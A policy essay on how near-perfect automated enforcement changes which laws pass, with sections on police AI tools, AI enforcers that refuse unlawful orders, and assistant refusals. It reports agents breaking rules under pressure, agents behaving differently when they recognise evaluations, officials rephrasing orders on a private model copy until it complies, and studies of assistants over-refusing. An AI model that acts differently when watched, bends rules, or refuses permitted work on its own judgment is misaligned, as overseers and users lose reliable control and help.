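Suppose a legislature passes a ban only if its benefit exceeds the cost of enforcing it plus the political damage from annoying the people it penalises. It is considering two bans, each with a benefit of £1 million a year. One would prohibit putting the wrong rubbish in a recycling bin, which 600,000 voters each do once a year. The other would prohibit flying a drone over a park, which 30,000 voters each do once a year.

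Dealing with a breach costs £50 with officers and £1 with cameras. Legislators count the political harm of penalising an ordinary voter as equal to £20, but only £2 for a drone pilot, because most other voters dislike drones.

| Ban and method | Enforcement cost | Political cost | Total | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling, officers, 2% of breaches | £600,000 | £240,000 | £840,000 | Yes |
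| Recycling, cameras, 99% of breaches | £594,000 | £11,880,000 | £12,474,000 | No |
| Drones, officers, 99% of breaches | £1,485,000 | £59,400 | £1,544,400 | No |
| Drones, cameras, 99% of breaches | £29,700 | £59,400 | £89,100 | Yes |

The recycling ban passes when officers enforce it against a few people and fails when cameras enforce it against nearly everyone. Better enforcement would probably increase the ban's benefit too, but the ban would still fail even if that benefit rose tenfold, to £10 million. Deterrence would not make it pass either. If nine in ten people started sorting their rubbish properly, the remaining fines would still cost legislators about £1.25 million, before counting any resentment among the people who had changed their habits.

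The drone ban shows the opposite effect. Strict enforcement by officers would cost more than the ban is worth, but cameras make it cheap. The small number of drone pilots matters more here than the ban's unpopularity, since the ban would still pass if legislators cared about pilots as much as about anyone else. It would fail only if legislators gave each penalised pilot a weight of more than about £33. A small group that organises well, as farmers often do, might reach that figure, but most would not.

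If legislators behave like this, near-certain enforcement makes it harder to ban what most people do but easier to ban what only a few people do. Legislators can also make an unpopular ban easier to pass by applying it to fewer people. A ban on loud music after 10 p.m. might fail if it covered every home, but pass if it covered only rented flats.

The example leaves out fines. If each drone pilot paid £50, the government would collect £1,485,000 a year, nearly one and a half times the ban's other benefit. If the government came to depend on this money, it would have a reason to keep the ban even after the drones stopped bothering anyone. Paying the fines into a fund that returns an equal share to every resident would remove that reason.

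### Starting from the laws a country already has

No country could start over with only 20 prohibitions. If a government bought automated enforcement without changing its laws, broad laws that are now seldom enforced would always be enforced. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, raised this danger in 2026. TechRadar's essay describes the result of raising enforcement from 1% to 99% as a "minefield of minor violations".

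It therefore matters which change comes first. Under the earlier measure, which weights each prohibited act by the chance of a response, the broad order blocks 8 acts. If the legislature repeals 380 prohibitions first, the total falls to 0.4 and then rises to 19.8 when the machines arrive. If the machines arrive first, the total rises to 396. A legislature that then repealed one prohibition a week would need more than seven years to reach the narrow order.

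Voters would probably demand relief sooner than that from laws that most of them break. The government might respond by switching off the cameras, as in Hawaii, instead of changing the law. People who break laws that few others break could wait much longer for relief.

Repealing everything first is difficult, though. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends reforms to English law, has helped Parliament repeal more than 3,000 obsolete Acts since 1965. Most of those Acts no longer affected anybody, so hardly anyone objected. The laws that matter most in the transition are those people still break every day, and many of them have determined supporters.

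A more practical rule would bar machines from enforcing a prohibition until the legislature has voted for it again, knowing that nearly every breach will bring a response. California did something similar with speeding. In 2023 it allowed six cities to install speed cameras under a programme that ends in 2032. Legislators had to decide what speed was worth punishing every time, and they set the threshold at 11 mph over the limit, with fines starting at $50.

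But this rule leaves the old prohibitions in force for human officers. People would face 99% enforcement of the 20 renewed prohibitions and 2% enforcement of the other 380, which would block 19.8 + 7.6 = 27.4 acts. By that measure, they would be less free than under either the broad order or the narrow one. Police could also still pick out almost anyone for a minor offence. The rule therefore needs a deadline after which any prohibition the legislature has not renewed lapses.

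### Keeping the list short

A country with a short list of prohibitions could give each one an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that one generation could not bind the next. James Madison replied that violent struggles over property would break out as each deadline approached. A short list makes the idea more manageable. If each prohibition lasted ten years, legislators would have to renew two a year in the narrow order and 40 in the broad one. They would still need an exception for crimes such as murder, so that a parliamentary deadlock could not make killing lawful.

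An expiry date removes a prohibition that has lost its support, but it does not stop legislators from adding one that is popular today. A constitution could make that harder by requiring a two-thirds majority for any new prohibition and a simple majority for repeal. This would block a ban that 40% of legislators opposed, but it would do little for people in the position of the drone pilots, because a popular ban can pass with far more than two-thirds of the vote. The 1986 law that created the crack sentences passed the House of Representatives by 392 votes to 16 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

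The United States is already trying a weak version of a fixed list of offences. The 2025 executive order told every federal agency to publish a list of the regulations it can enforce with criminal penalties, along with the state of mind that prosecutors have to prove. It "strongly discouraged" prosecuting anyone for an offence not on a list. The Department of Justice (2026) listed 62 offences. A consumer-finance regulator listed dozens more in May, according to Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026).

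These lists tell people more clearly what can send them to prison, but they are unlikely to narrow the law much. The Justice Department told its staff to prioritise offences it had enforced, threatened to enforce or intended to enforce, so its list mostly describes what it was doing anyway. The order exempts immigration and national security and does not affect the thousands of crimes in statutes. Agencies must update their lists at least once a year and can add offences as well as remove them. The order gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Under a binding version, a judge would have to dismiss any charge not on the list, and only the legislature could add offences.

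Legislators could broaden even a binding list without adding to it, by redefining an offence already on it. In 1988 Congress added one sentence to federal fraud law, expanding fraud to include schemes to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". Prosecutors used it against politicians and executives for many kinds of disloyalty until the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks in 2010. The narrow order should therefore require the same vote and delay for widening an existing offence as for adding a new prohibition.

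None of these voting rules does much to protect a small and unpopular group. A court can protect one if the constitution lets it strike down laws that reach further than their purpose requires. American courts usually uphold a criminal law if legislators could have had any rational reason for passing it, unless it affects a protected right such as free speech. Canadian courts apply a stricter test. In *R v Heywood* (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down, by five votes to four, a law that made it a crime for anyone convicted of certain sexual offences to loiter in a public park. The ban lasted for life and covered every park in the country, including remote ones where children seldom go. The majority held that it restricted liberty far more than protecting children required.

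Few groups have less support among voters than convicted sex offenders, so the case suggests that courts can help where elections do not. The one-vote margin also suggests that people should not rely too heavily on courts. A court can only remove the excess from a ban. Judges applying this test will uphold a ban that closely fits a lawful purpose, however many other prohibitions the legislature has passed.

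### Using AI to find laws to repeal

Legislators also have to know what the law contains before they can shorten it. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) collected about 1.8 million sections of American state statutes and 2.2 million sections of state regulations. A lawyer who read one section every five minutes, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 167 years to read them all.

The Stanford model that counted federal crimes can do much of this reading. In San Francisco, it searched about 16 million words of city law and found 528 reports that officials were legally required to write (Stanford RegLab, 2025). According to BABL AI's *Stanford AI Tool Targets Government “Policy Sludge” in Reform Push*, the city attorney then prepared a 351-page ordinance to abolish or merge more than a third of them, and said the city would probably never have attempted the project without the software.

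The software can also find signs that a law no longer serves a purpose. Surani and colleagues identified 1,119 reports to Congress that federal agencies had to make public, and found only 42 of them on the official website. A former member of Congress admitted that he had not generally looked at such reports. Prohibitions will be harder to repeal than requirements to write unread reports, because somebody usually still wants the prohibition. Software can show that nobody has enforced a ban for 50 years, but the legislature still has to decide whether the ban is useless or everyone obeys it.

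A searchable list of crimes is as useful to prosecutors as to reformers. Officials could use any of the 514 provisions that the earlier survey missed to charge someone they already wanted to pursue. A government that commissions such a search should therefore suspend prosecutions under any forgotten provision until the legislature votes to keep it.

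## AI systems as enforcers

The software that helps officials find laws to repeal can also help them find people who break those laws. By late 2026, American police and immigration agencies were using AI to detect acts, identify people and judge behaviour, but officers still made the stops and arrests.

### What police already use

An automated licence plate reader photographs every plate that passes it. When many readers share a network, software can trace a car's movements over several weeks. *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, reports that Flock Safety, the leading supplier, has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States. Flock estimates that they helped with over a million investigations in 2025. American police recorded roughly seven million violent and property crimes in 2024, so even if each investigation concerned a different crime, the cameras would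 have helped with only about one in seven.

Licence-plate cameras can record more than plates. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can’t Keep Up With Flock’s AI Surveillance*, imagine a woman driving to a peaceful protest against immigration policy. A plate reader trained to recognise text reads the slogan on her bumper sticker and sends an alert. With such a system, an officer who disliked a bumper sticker could search a whole city for it instead of waiting for the car to pass.

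Mistaken identifications have already put innocent people in jail. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps at a house in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Face-recognition software had identified her from billions of photographs collected from the internet. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges, as Vagle (2026) reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place, and Vagle thinks an investigation before the arrest would readily have found it.

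Other systems assess behaviour. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes a US Border Patrol programme in which AI scans plate-reader records and flags cars with "suspicious" driving patterns for officers to pull over. Teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people for stops and searches because of patterns in their finances. ELITE, a tool Palantir built for the immigration agency ICE, maps possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct. An officer who had used it to choose where to raid testified that he did not know what evidence its recommendations were based on.

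No law prohibits an odd route or an unusual pattern of payments, so flagging them does not detect a breach. It only directs officers' attention to someone, and they then need a lawful reason to stop the car. Under *Whren*, a minor traffic offence is enough. According to Laperruque, the police in these cases concealed what had led them to the driver, and it came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. So far, this kind of AI has supported broad, seldom-enforced law more than narrow, always-enforced law, because it helps officials choose which few offenders to punish while most still go unpunished.

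Fraud detection is closer to what a system of narrow, always-enforced laws would need, because it looks for illegal acts, such as forging a cheque, rather than legal ones, such as taking a long drive. The US Treasury credited machine learning with preventing or recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Britain's welfare department has used it to flag suspicious claims for benefit advances, which staff then check.

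### Kolt's three dangers

Kolt forecasts a much larger role for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They might watch CCTV for traffic offences and issue citations themselves. In time they might decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom.

The argument is that enforcement is partial today because people and organisations can attend to only so much. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale would remove that limit, so even the most minor breach could bring a penalty. The journalist James Ball's *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) gives some support for this. Just over a decade ago, the US National Security Agency was collecting far more data than it could analyse, and the only success it could show Congress was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Language models can now analyse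 such data as it arrives, and Ball concludes that only policy and budgets prevent pervasive surveillance. That seems right for breaches that leave a record, such as tax evasion, but less so for an assault at home.

Kolt thinks perfect enforcement would bring three dangers. It would crush resistance to unjust laws, for instance if AI agents policed online conversation. It could also block reform, because people who challenged a law might face a penalty before a court had heard them. Finally, it would give great power to the companies or governments that control the agents. If people lost control of the agents, the agents might enforce the law unpredictably.

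A short list of crimes reduces the first two dangers. The narrow order does not prohibit criticising the government, so its agents would have no reason to police conversation unless somebody changed the list or their instructions. A court could protect people who challenge a law by suspending penalties until it had ruled. The danger from concentrated power remains, because the agents would be able to police much more than the crimes on the list.

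### When enforcers refuse

Anyone who wants to impose an unjust order on a country has so far needed many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. On 9 November 1989, crowds gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin after a muddled announcement that East Germans could travel. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control, opened the gate, although he had no order to let them all through and his superiors had given him no clear instructions.

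Human enforcers can refuse to carry out unjust laws or orders, but this check often fails. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his men that they were about to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse those who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. Officials can also refuse to enforce good laws, as many in the American South did after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools.

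Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI could remove even this unreliable check. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever directs them but not to the law. A henchman obeys the law when a breach would get its boss into trouble and breaks it when the boss would gain. It does not fear prison, so the offer of a lighter sentence gives it no reason to testify against its boss. Its owner may also be able to erase its memory.

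In one example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If his eyesight suffers, he can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. But if the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

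O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require "law-following AI", especially in government. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal but would refuse to do anything illegal, much as soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. Language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They would not require an agent to obey every minor regulation, and they would let it take some legal risk in doubtful cases.

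They also expect privacy to benefit, because a state that could trust AI agents to obey the law would have less reason to search and monitor their users. A narrow order could then rely on the agents' design for some of its near-certain enforcement and use fewer cameras. But this enforcement would work by prevention, so an agent's owner could not choose to break the law through it and accept the penalty.

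Claude's constitution, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, makes a similar argument about refusal. The January 2026 version points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many hands, including soldiers and officials. Anthropic worries that AI could make these helpers unnecessary, so it wants Claude to regard itself as one of the hands and refuse to take part, even if Anthropic asks.

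The two approaches differ when the law itself is the problem. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order but might carry out a legal order that served a tyrant. Under the constitution, Claude considers whether power is legitimate, which depends on how someone gained it, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Kolt notes that compliance with the law is not among the constitution's "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do whatever the instructions.

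### Who decides what is unlawful?

Refusal by AI agents is a stronger check on officials under a narrow law than under a broad one. Under a broad law, an agent that checked only for legality would do little to stop selective prosecution, because an order to arrest a troublesome journalist could rest on a true charge. Under a narrow law, the charge would usually be invented, so the agent could more easily recognise the order as unlawful, unless the official deceived it with false evidence.

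Someone would still have to decide harder cases, and that could be the model, its maker, the government or the courts. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been fighting over part of this question. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts on 25 September 2026, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

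Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

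Both sides have a reasonable worry. Voters did not give Anthropic the power to decide which military operations its software supports. But if a government can exclude any supplier that sets limits, AI systems will refuse only what the government permits them to refuse. The dispute also concerns conduct that may be lawful. Ball points out that federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that reveals who runs an anonymous account, so an AI agent that refused only illegal requests might well help them.

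Courts seem the best final judges, since they are independent of the buyer and the seller. An AI enforcer that judged an order unlawful could decline it and refer the question to a judge on call, much as police ask a judge for a warrant. If the order could not wait, officials could carry it out themselves. They would have to find people willing to do it and to answer for it afterwards, so the old human check would still apply.

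The agent should only refuse and say so. An enforcer that pretended to obey while secretly deleting warrants would exercise uncontrolled power of its own, even if each warrant was unjust. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes levels of disobedience according to how much autonomy an agent has, and explores when disobeying becomes a liability.

### One model with many copies

This approach assumes that agents follow their rules, but the evidence is mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined agents that handle purchasing under environmental rules. Even when the rule was built into an agent's instructions, compliance also depended on what managers preferred, what other agents did and how urgent the deadline was. Stating the fine for a breach could lead agents to treat a legal duty as a calculation that favoured breaking the law. The parents at the Israeli day-care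 centres seem to have responded to a fine similarly.

Weak enforcement is more dangerous with an agent that calculates like this. Suppose a breach saves a company £50 and the fine is £1,000. If officials punish 2% of breaches, the expected fine is £20, and the agent would break the law whenever it could. If they punish 99%, the expected fine is £990, and the agent would comply. The high probability of enforcement in the narrow order might therefore restrain AI agents more than it restrains people, who often obey a law without calculating. But the study also gives reason to worry about AI enforcers. A police agent whose manager wants more arrests may bend the rules on evidence, as a purchasing agent under pressure to save money bends the rules on pollution.

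Testing can miss such failures. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognize evaluations and behave differently during them. A superhuman agent might avoid obvious breaches during a test and commit others that people could not detect.

AI enforcers that appear separate could also share the same biases and make the same mistakes. Kolt expects most legal agents to use one of a handful of underlying models, because the leading models perform so much better than the rest. Suppose an unlawful order works only if at least 71 of 100 officers obey it, and each officer has an independent 40% chance of refusing. The order will fail about 98% of the time. If 100 copies of one model replace the officers, and all decide alike with the same 40% chance of refusing, the order will fail only 40% of the time.

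Real officers influence one another, as the men at Józefów probably did, so the 98% figure is too high. A model could also be far more dependable than a person. One that refused 99% of unlawful orders would do slightly better than the 100 officers. However, officials could try different wordings on a private copy until one worked, then send that wording to every other copy. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, they would have about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Human officers would remember the failed attempts, and one might tell a journalist.

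### Assistants that decline to help

AI can also enforce the law without any official. People increasingly use AI assistants to write letters, move money and find information, and AI companies train these assistants to decline many requests that involve breaking a rule. If someone needs the assistant's help to break a rule, a refusal prevents them from breaking it.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether AI assistants distinguish between rules that deserve obedience and rules that don't. They built a set of 1,290 requests for help evading rules, most of which involved a rule with a serious defect. Some of these rules came from an authority with no right to impose them, while others were unjust, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The rules came from sources ranging from national governments to landlords and employers. In one case, a journalist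 under an authoritarian government asked for help getting around censorship. The researchers kept only cases where a reasonable person would see the problem immediately, and removed those where the method of evasion, such as forgery, gave a separate reason to refuse.

The 18 model configurations tested declined 75.4% of requests to evade defective rules. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases. They helped with only 24.6% of requests, so in at least roughly a third of cases they engaged with the defect and still declined. One model wrote the requests and another classified the answers, so the figures may not match what real users experience. They still suggest that these models can often recognise a bad rule but may refuse to help someone evade it anyway.

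Refusals affect the broad order much more than the narrow one. Suppose a tenth of the broad order's 400 prohibited acts require an assistant's help, and assistants refuse three-quarters of the time. They would block 30 acts, whereas the police block an expected 8. In the narrow order, only two of the 20 acts would need an assistant, and officials already respond to 99% of breaches, so refusals would change almost nothing. Widespread refusal could therefore move a country with a broad law towards the broad-perfect order without a vote or new cameras. People could weaken this effect by switching to a more permissive model or doing without one.

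Kazeev and Phan defend a strict rule. They argue that most lawbreaking is self-interested conduct that harms other people, such as fraud, theft and bribery, rather than civil disobedience. They would have AI refuse to help with such conduct even where it is locally normal. Their argument is a good reason to refuse a swindler, but it does not justify refusing the journalist, since a model that can recognise censorship need not treat her as a typical lawbreaker.

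Researchers on "legal alignment", who study how to design AI that follows the law, do not want it to obey unconditionally. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat compliance with law as a minimum standard. They think a well-designed system would clearly refuse to carry out laws that support slavery, genocide or racial discrimination. They also cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that it is good that people can resist a law. They are less sure whether AI should refuse laws that are unjust in more ordinary ways, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. If AI systems chose which laws to follow, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone.

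One possible safeguard against AI enforcing unjust laws is to align it with international human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 forbids slavery, so an assistant that followed it could have helped Thomas Garrett hide a fugitive slave. But the Declaration does not mention sexual orientation, and the UN Human Rights Committee did not find that a sodomy law violated human rights until 1994. An assistant built on this standard in 1960 would probably have refused to help a gay couple in Illinois avoid the police. Human rights would give AI a reason to resist some of the worst laws, but it would still enforce others that most governments did not yet recognise as unjust.

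A better rule for assistants would depend on the harm an act does to other people. Assistants should refuse to help with killing, theft and fraud, whatever the law says. For a minor offence that harms nobody else, they could explain the law and the likely penalty, then let the user decide. They should not secretly report users. Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, warns that language models could easily become informers. A user who is refused help can look for it elsewhere, but may never get that chance if the assistant informs on them.

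### Comparing the safeguards

Five safeguards could limit the risks of AI enforcement.

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control over sensors, models and penalties | No single official or company can use the whole system alone | The separate bodies may cooperate, or their models may share a flaw |
| Public logs | Outsiders can find favouritism and hidden reasons for a stop | Exposes abuse but does not stop it |
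| Appeal to a person | Corrects mistakes in individual cases | Helps only those who appeal, and reviewers may trust the machine too much |
| Delay before rules change | Gives courts and voters time to object | A determined majority can wait |
| Systems limited to listed offences | Officials cannot easily use them against other conduct | Does not prevent a false accusation of a listed crime |

Divided control works best if the models come from different makers. Suppose two models each catch 99% of breaches and wrongly flag 0.1% of lawful acts, and a penalty requires both to agree. If their errors were independent, the 9,990 false positives in the earlier example of 10 million acts would fall to about ten, and the models would still jointly catch 98% of breaches. If both models had learned the same mistakes from the same data, requiring them to agree would remove few false positives. A government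 should therefore measure how often the models make the same errors before it relies on their agreement.

A useful log would record every search, who made it and why, but would not reveal the movements of the people searched for. Seets mentions several investigations into police officers who misused Flock's technology, including for stalking. An outside auditor could look for an officer who repeatedly searched for the same plate without a case number. Kolt and colleagues also want outsiders to have access to the specifications and standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. Those belong in the log because a new instruction can change whom a system flags even if the law stays the same. Kolt and colleagues suggest certification for high-risk uses, testing before and after deployment, and reports of incidents in which AI breaks the law.

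An appeal to a human loses much of its value if the reviewer asks the same model again. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of the innocent people it assesses. If a reviewer made independent mistakes at the same rate, only 0.25% of innocent people would be flagged and then lose their appeals. If the appeals went to another copy of the model that repeated its decisions, the full 5% would lose. For a serious crime, someone also has to check the evidence before the arrest, because a successful appeal afterward would come too late to keep an innocent person out of jail, as it would have for Angela Lipps.

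Delay should apply to changes in the model as well as the law, because an updated model may classify more conduct as fraud than the old one did. Operators could immediately correct an error that punishes innocent people, but any change that catches more conduct would have to wait for testing and a public vote. This would slow the response to a new kind of fraud, perhaps by months, so an emergency change could take effect at once if it expired automatically.

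Limiting AI systems to the listed offences is the most direct way to protect a narrow order, provided the limit is technical. A general-purpose model instructed to ignore everything except 20 crimes can still detect other conduct, and officials can rewrite the instruction in a minute. A detector that recognises only forged cheques would need retraining before anyone could use it to find protesters. But homicide and fraud take too many forms for such detectors to catch them all, so a narrow order would still need some general-purpose models. It should keep those models away from live camera feeds until a judge has authorised an investigation of a particular crime.
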